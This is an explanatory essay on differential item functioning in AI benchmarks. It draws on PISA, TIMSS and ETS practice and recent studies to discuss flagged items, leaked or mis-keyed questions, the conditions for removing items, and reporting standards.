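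In mathematics, 115 of the 125 groups shared the international parameters on more than 85% of the items, according to the OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?*, an annex to the 2022 results. But in reading, 34 of Viet Nam's 87 items needed separate parameters, and the OECD could not establish a strong link between the country's results and the international scale. The OECD's *Reader's Guide* to the 2025 round lists that round's technical report as forthcoming, so the 2022 procedure is the latest that is fully documented.

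The OECD's technical report states that separate parameters reduce measurement error without introducing bias. Whether they introduce bias depends on the cause of the DIF. Suppose four of 20 Rasch items are about probability, and they are 1 unit harder in one country because its schools do not teach the subject. With shared parameters, the country's estimated ability is about 0.2 units lower than if its schools taught probability. Using separate difficulties for those four items removes this difference, which hides a real weakness if probability belongs in the test.

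### Differential test functioning

DIF concerns a single item, but most readers of a leaderboard see only total scores. Differential test functioning is a difference between groups in the expected total at equal ability. It is the sum of the differences on the items:

D(θ) = Σ[P_F(θ) − P_R(θ)]

P_F and P_R are the probabilities that members of the focal and reference groups with ability θ succeed on an item. Raju, van der Linden and Fleer (1995) measured the overall effect by averaging D² over the abilities in the focal group.

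Briggs notes that DIF on different items can cancel or accumulate. If the focal group's chance of success is 10 percentage points lower on ten items and 10 points higher on ten others, D is zero. If its chance is 45% instead of 50% on each of 20 items, every item has a Δ of about −0.5 and counts as negligible, but together the items lower the group's expected score by one point. That could decide a close comparison on a 100-item benchmark.

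Items can be flawed even when their biases cancel in the total score. Suppose one developer's models have seen ten leaked items and gain 10 percentage points on each, while a scoring error costs them 10 points on each of ten other items. The two errors cancel, so the total is right. If the benchmark's makers correct only the scoring, the total will be one correct answer too high on average. The errors could also stop cancelling in a shortened version of the benchmark, which might contain more items of one kind than the other, or in a score for a single topic, which might contain only one kind. They may cancel for average models but not for strong ones, or in a comparison of two developers but not when either is compared with a third.

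An analysis that matches models on the total score cannot detect differential test functioning. Among models with 70 right answers, each group averages exactly 70, so the differences between groups on individual items must add up to zero. DIF that cancels in such an analysis is therefore no evidence that the total is fair. The researcher needs anchor items known to be sound, or evidence from outside the benchmark.

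### Ten flagged items and two rankings

Suppose models A and B, from different developers, take a benchmark of 100 items. A DIF test on other models from the same developers has flagged ten of the items:

| Items | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 72 | 70 | A by 2 |
| The ten flagged items | 9 | 4 | A by 5 |
| The other ninety | 63 | 66 | B by 3 |

Dropping the flagged items reverses the order. Whether that is an improvement depends on why A did better on them, which can't be determined from the table. If the ten items leaked into A's training data, its 9 correct answers there are poor evidence of ability, and the other ninety items give the fairer comparison. If the ten are the benchmark's only geometry items and A is better at geometry, the full score is the right one for a benchmark of general mathematics.

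The scoring may also be at fault. Suppose B solved five of the six flagged items it appears to have failed, but the scoring program rejected the way it wrote the answers. After rescoring, B has 9 of the ten flagged items and 75 overall, and it leads with or without those ten.

No test on the right and wrong answers can show which of these explanations is correct. Testing more models from both developers would make the estimate of the DIF more precise but wouldn't reveal the cause. To find the cause, someone has to read the items and the responses, or find out what was in the training data.

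Both leads may also be due to which items were selected. Suppose A alone solved 16 of the 100 items, including five of the flagged ones, and B alone solved 14, none of them flagged. A's lead of 2 items then has a standard error of about 5.5, and B's lead of 3 on the 90 unflagged items has a standard error of 5, so neither lead would reliably hold on a new set of similar items.

Close scores like these are easy to manipulate. Someone who wanted B to win could remove three items that only A had solved, and B would lead 70 to 69. Each removal might have a plausible explanation, since nearly every item has some unusual feature.

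### Items that are faulty for every model

A DIF test can miss a serious fault that affects all groups alike. Suppose that in every model family, strong models answer a yes-or-no item correctly 90% of the time and weak models 60%. If the answer key is wrong, strong models are marked correct 10% of the time and weak models 40%. The item then rewards weak models, but it has no DIF because these rates are the same in every family.

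Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, separate such faults from DIF and describe four kinds: a wrong answer key, incorrect or inconsistent scoring, an ambiguous question, and a question that requires something outside the construct. They look for items whose results do not fit with the rest of the benchmark. For each pair of items, they find the best prediction of one item's results from the other's, requiring that the prediction never fall as the other result improves. They then calculate the share of variance this prediction explains, give it the sign of the overall association, and average these values over all of an item's partners. For two right-or-wrong items with a correlation of 0.4, the value is 0.16. For a wrongly keyed item paired with sound ones, it tends to be close to zero or negative.

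Hardy and colleagues tested the method on high-school mathematics questions, GSM8K, five subjects of MMLU and two tests taken by people. Earlier reviews had identified faulty items in all five datasets. The method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, was consistently among the best. Even with a good AUC, reviewers may have to check many sound items to find the faulty ones. If 50 of 1,000 items are faulty and the AUC is 0.8, an average of 190 sound items will rank above each faulty one.

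The comparison may overstate how well methods of this type perform. Some of the labels came from a 2025 study by Truong and colleagues, who had used associations between items to decide which ones to review first, so faults that don't affect these associations could be missing from the labels. The method also works best if one ability dominates the benchmark. On a benchmark with 90 recall items and 10 reasoning items, the reasoning items would fit less well with the rest and could look suspicious for that reason alone. The method does not identify the cause of a misfit, so Hardy and colleagues offer it as a filter for human review.

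In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for items on which better models do worse. They ranked six models by their performance on each benchmark and collected 20 answers per item from each model. They flagged an item if success fell along the ranking by more than chance would explain, at the 5% level. The share of flagged items depended heavily on which models they used, as these four of their six benchmarks show:

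| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Models from several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

Hu and colleagues found real faults in content and scoring among the flagged items, but they treat a flag as a reason to inspect an item, not as proof that it is faulty. The GSM8K results support this caution. The share of flagged items rose from 4–9% with a single model family to 28% with several, even though a wrong answer key is wrong for every model. DIF between families could explain much of the increase, because a weaker model from one family can beat a stronger one from another on a sound item.

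The high flag rates on GPQA do not show that half of its items are faulty either, because a correct but difficult item can be flagged. On a hard multiple-choice item, a strong model may choose the same tempting wrong option in all 20 runs, while a weak model guesses and is right a quarter of the time.

### Conditions for each decision

The following conditions are a synthesis of the practice of ETS, TIMSS and PISA and the research on benchmarks. No testing organization has adopted them in this form. A benchmark's makers should drop an item for DIF only if all five hold:

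1. The difference is large, for example category C on the ETS scale.
2. It recurs in models that the researcher did not use to find it.
3. It has a known cause outside the construct.
4. Nobody can repair the item.
5. The remaining items still cover the topic.

Cichrová and colleagues note that items with negligible DIF generally need no further inspection. This applies only to unexplained differences. If the benchmark's makers discover a wrong answer key, they should correct it, however small its effect.

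The second condition guards against false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have real DIF. If a test at the 5% level detects 16 of them, it will also flag about 49 of the other 980, so about three quarters of the 65 flags will be false. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* makes the same point about tests on which the share of flagged items is close to 5%. It adds that a stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more real DIF, and it supports reviewing flagged items. If the makers test the 65 items again on unrelated models, they can expect only two or three of the false flags to recur.

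The third condition is usually the hardest to meet. Reviewers can find a plausible explanation in the wording of almost any item, so that alone is not enough. Better evidence comes from a translation record, a rescored set of answers, or an edit that removes the DIF while a control edit does not. The fifth condition follows from the ETS rule that the test plan comes first. If every geometry item is defective, the benchmark's makers should write new ones or stop claiming that the score covers geometry.

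Repairing an item is better than removing it when the cause of the DIF can be corrected without changing what the item measures. The benchmark's makers should then rescore or rerun every model and give the benchmark a new version number, so that nobody compares old scores with new ones.

An item should stay in the score, with its DIF reported, if the cause of the DIF is part of the construct (the benign DIF of the previous section). It should also stay if the cause is unknown, because removing it could remove a real difference in ability as easily as an error. In some studies, the difference is what the researcher wants to measure. For example, in a test of whether models can cope with rewording, dropping the items that models get wrong because of the rewording would make every model look robust. Those items should stay as long as the new wording preserves the meaning.

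Benchmarks that estimate ability with IRT can use PISA's remedy of estimating separate item parameters for one group. This is risky when the groups are model families, since the DIF may reflect a real strength or weakness of one family. It also requires far more models per family than most benchmarks have.

A benchmark's makers should fix the criteria for these decisions before they see which models would gain, and they should apply each decision to every model. TIMSS can delete an item for one country because IRT allows for the difficulty of the missing item, which a simple percentage does not do. A model with 70 right answers out of 100 rises to 73.7% if the makers delete five items that it failed, even if those items were hard rather than biased.

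### Applying the conditions

Many disputed items fall into one of four types:

| Type of item | First choice | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Correct it and run every model again | Drop it in that language |
| Wrong answer key | Correct the key and rescore stored answers | Drop it if no single answer is right |
| Leaked item | Replace it with a new item on the same topic | Drop it for every model |
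| Culture-specific question | Keep it if the culture is part of the construct | Adapt it, replace it or drop it |

The German version of the girl scouts problem in MGSM is mistranslated, which is simple to repair. The old German answers can't be used, because the models answered a different question. The makers need to rerun the problem in German but not in the other ten languages. Until then, they can leave it out of every model's German score. If they compare languages, they should leave it out of every language's score, so that all the scores cover the same problems.

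Correcting a wrong answer key normally doesn't require running the models again. A wrong key can also create DIF. Suppose one developer's models memorized the published answers, including the wrong one. They would get credit for repeating the error, while equally able models would lose a point for solving the problem correctly. Correcting the key would lower the first group's scores and raise the second's, and the benchmark's makers should accept that result whoever it favors.

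Slightly rewording a leaked item does not repair it, because a model may have learned the method along with the answer. The benchmark's makers have to replace or drop the item for all models, including those that never saw it. Leaks are hard to prove, though, and a better result on the original than on a new variant is not enough evidence to drop the item. In that case, the makers can publish scores on both versions. If most of a benchmark has leaked, dropping individual items will not fix it, and it is better to build a new one.

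A question about American traffic law illustrates the fourth type. If a benchmark measures what drivers in the United States need to know, a model family that has learned little American law deserves its lower score, but in a benchmark of reasoning across languages, the same question tests irrelevant knowledge. The benchmark's makers could replace it with a question about local law in each language, but they would have to check the new versions for DIF because those may differ in difficulty. They could also add the relevant law to the prompt, which turns the question into a test of reading and reasoning.

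### The case against routine removal

Dropping every item with moderate or large DIF could change what the benchmark measures. If a benchmark has many recall items and only a few reasoning items, the reasoning items may be the only ones flagged, and dropping them would leave a test of recall. The new benchmark would look cleaner because its remaining items agree with one another.

Each added comparison would also remove more items. Paquin and Jain's results for three model families imply that a strict rule would have deleted two thirds of MMLU, and adding a fourth family could only have reduced the rest. Eventually the remaining items would cover only what is equally difficult for every group. A developer whose models had made unusual progress in one area would get no credit for it, because the progress would cause DIF.

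Routine removal also gives researchers too much influence over the result. They choose the groups, the anchors, the number of abilities and the threshold, and each choice changes which items get removed. When two models are close, as in the near ties that Zheng and Yang studied, some combination of these choices will often favor the model the researcher prefers. A researcher can arrive at that combination without intending to deceive, by trying several analyses and stopping at the one that looks most sensible.

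The opposing argument is that known defects should not stay in a score for the sake of continuity. A footnote does little good if news reports and buyers copy only the main number. For example, anyone who relied on GPT-5's original French score on MGSM would have seriously underestimated the model.

This argument is decisive for known defects, but it does not apply to items that were flagged for no known reason. The German mistranslation is an error whichever models it harms, and the makers could have found it without DIF analysis. An unexplained flag shows only that equally able models perform differently on the item, which may be useful information. ETS does remove category C items that reviewers judge only possibly unfair, but its scores can decide whether a person enters a profession, so it has good reason to give the test-taker the benefit of the doubt. A benchmark's makers can usually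 publish both scores instead.

### What to publish

A reader can check a decision about flagged items only with the data behind it. A benchmark's makers should publish:

- every model's result on every item, including repeated runs, with the exact model version and settings;
- the groups they compared, and which models share a base model;
- the anchor items and how they chose them;
- the size and uncertainty of the DIF for every item, including those they did not flag;
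- the decision on each flagged item and the reason for it;
- the scores and rankings with and without the flagged items.

TIMSS sets a useful standard for reporting item statistics. Its tables show how many students received each item, how many answered it correctly, how strongly success on it correlated with performance on the rest of the test, and how many chose each wrong option. For answers that people score, two scorers independently grade a sample, and TIMSS flags an item in any country where they agree less than 85% of the time. AI benchmarks that use a language model as the judge could likewise report how often the judge agrees with human scorers.

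*Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares publishing only a benchmark's total scores to reporting a single exam average. It notes that the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the professional guidelines for test makers, call for expert review and a trial of the items before a test is used. Test makers also monitor reused items, because a sudden change in an item's statistics can mean that it has leaked. None of these checks is possible with total scores alone. Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public repository of item-level results.

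Scores without the flagged items need to be compared with scores after removing the same number of items at random, as in Zheng and Yang's study. In the example of models A and B, removing ten items at random would put B ahead about 8% of the time. Reporting this figure beside the two scores would show that the reversal was unusual for a cut of that size, but it would not show which ranking is right.

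The makers can also show how the results depend on their other choices. *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* applies this approach, called specification curve analysis, to PISA's 2018 mathematics data. It examines the form of the IRT model, the selection of items, and the treatment of DIF, missing answers and the effects of an item's position in the test. If a machine-learning model leads under nearly every reasonable combination of these choices, its lead doesn't depend on the decision about a few flagged items.

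If a benchmark's makers publish its items, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. The makers can avoid this by releasing the response matrix with code numbers and topic labels in place of the questions. Outside researchers could then repeat the DIF tests and recalculate the scores. They would still need to read an item to find out why it shows DIF, so the makers would have to give some independent reviewers access to the full text.
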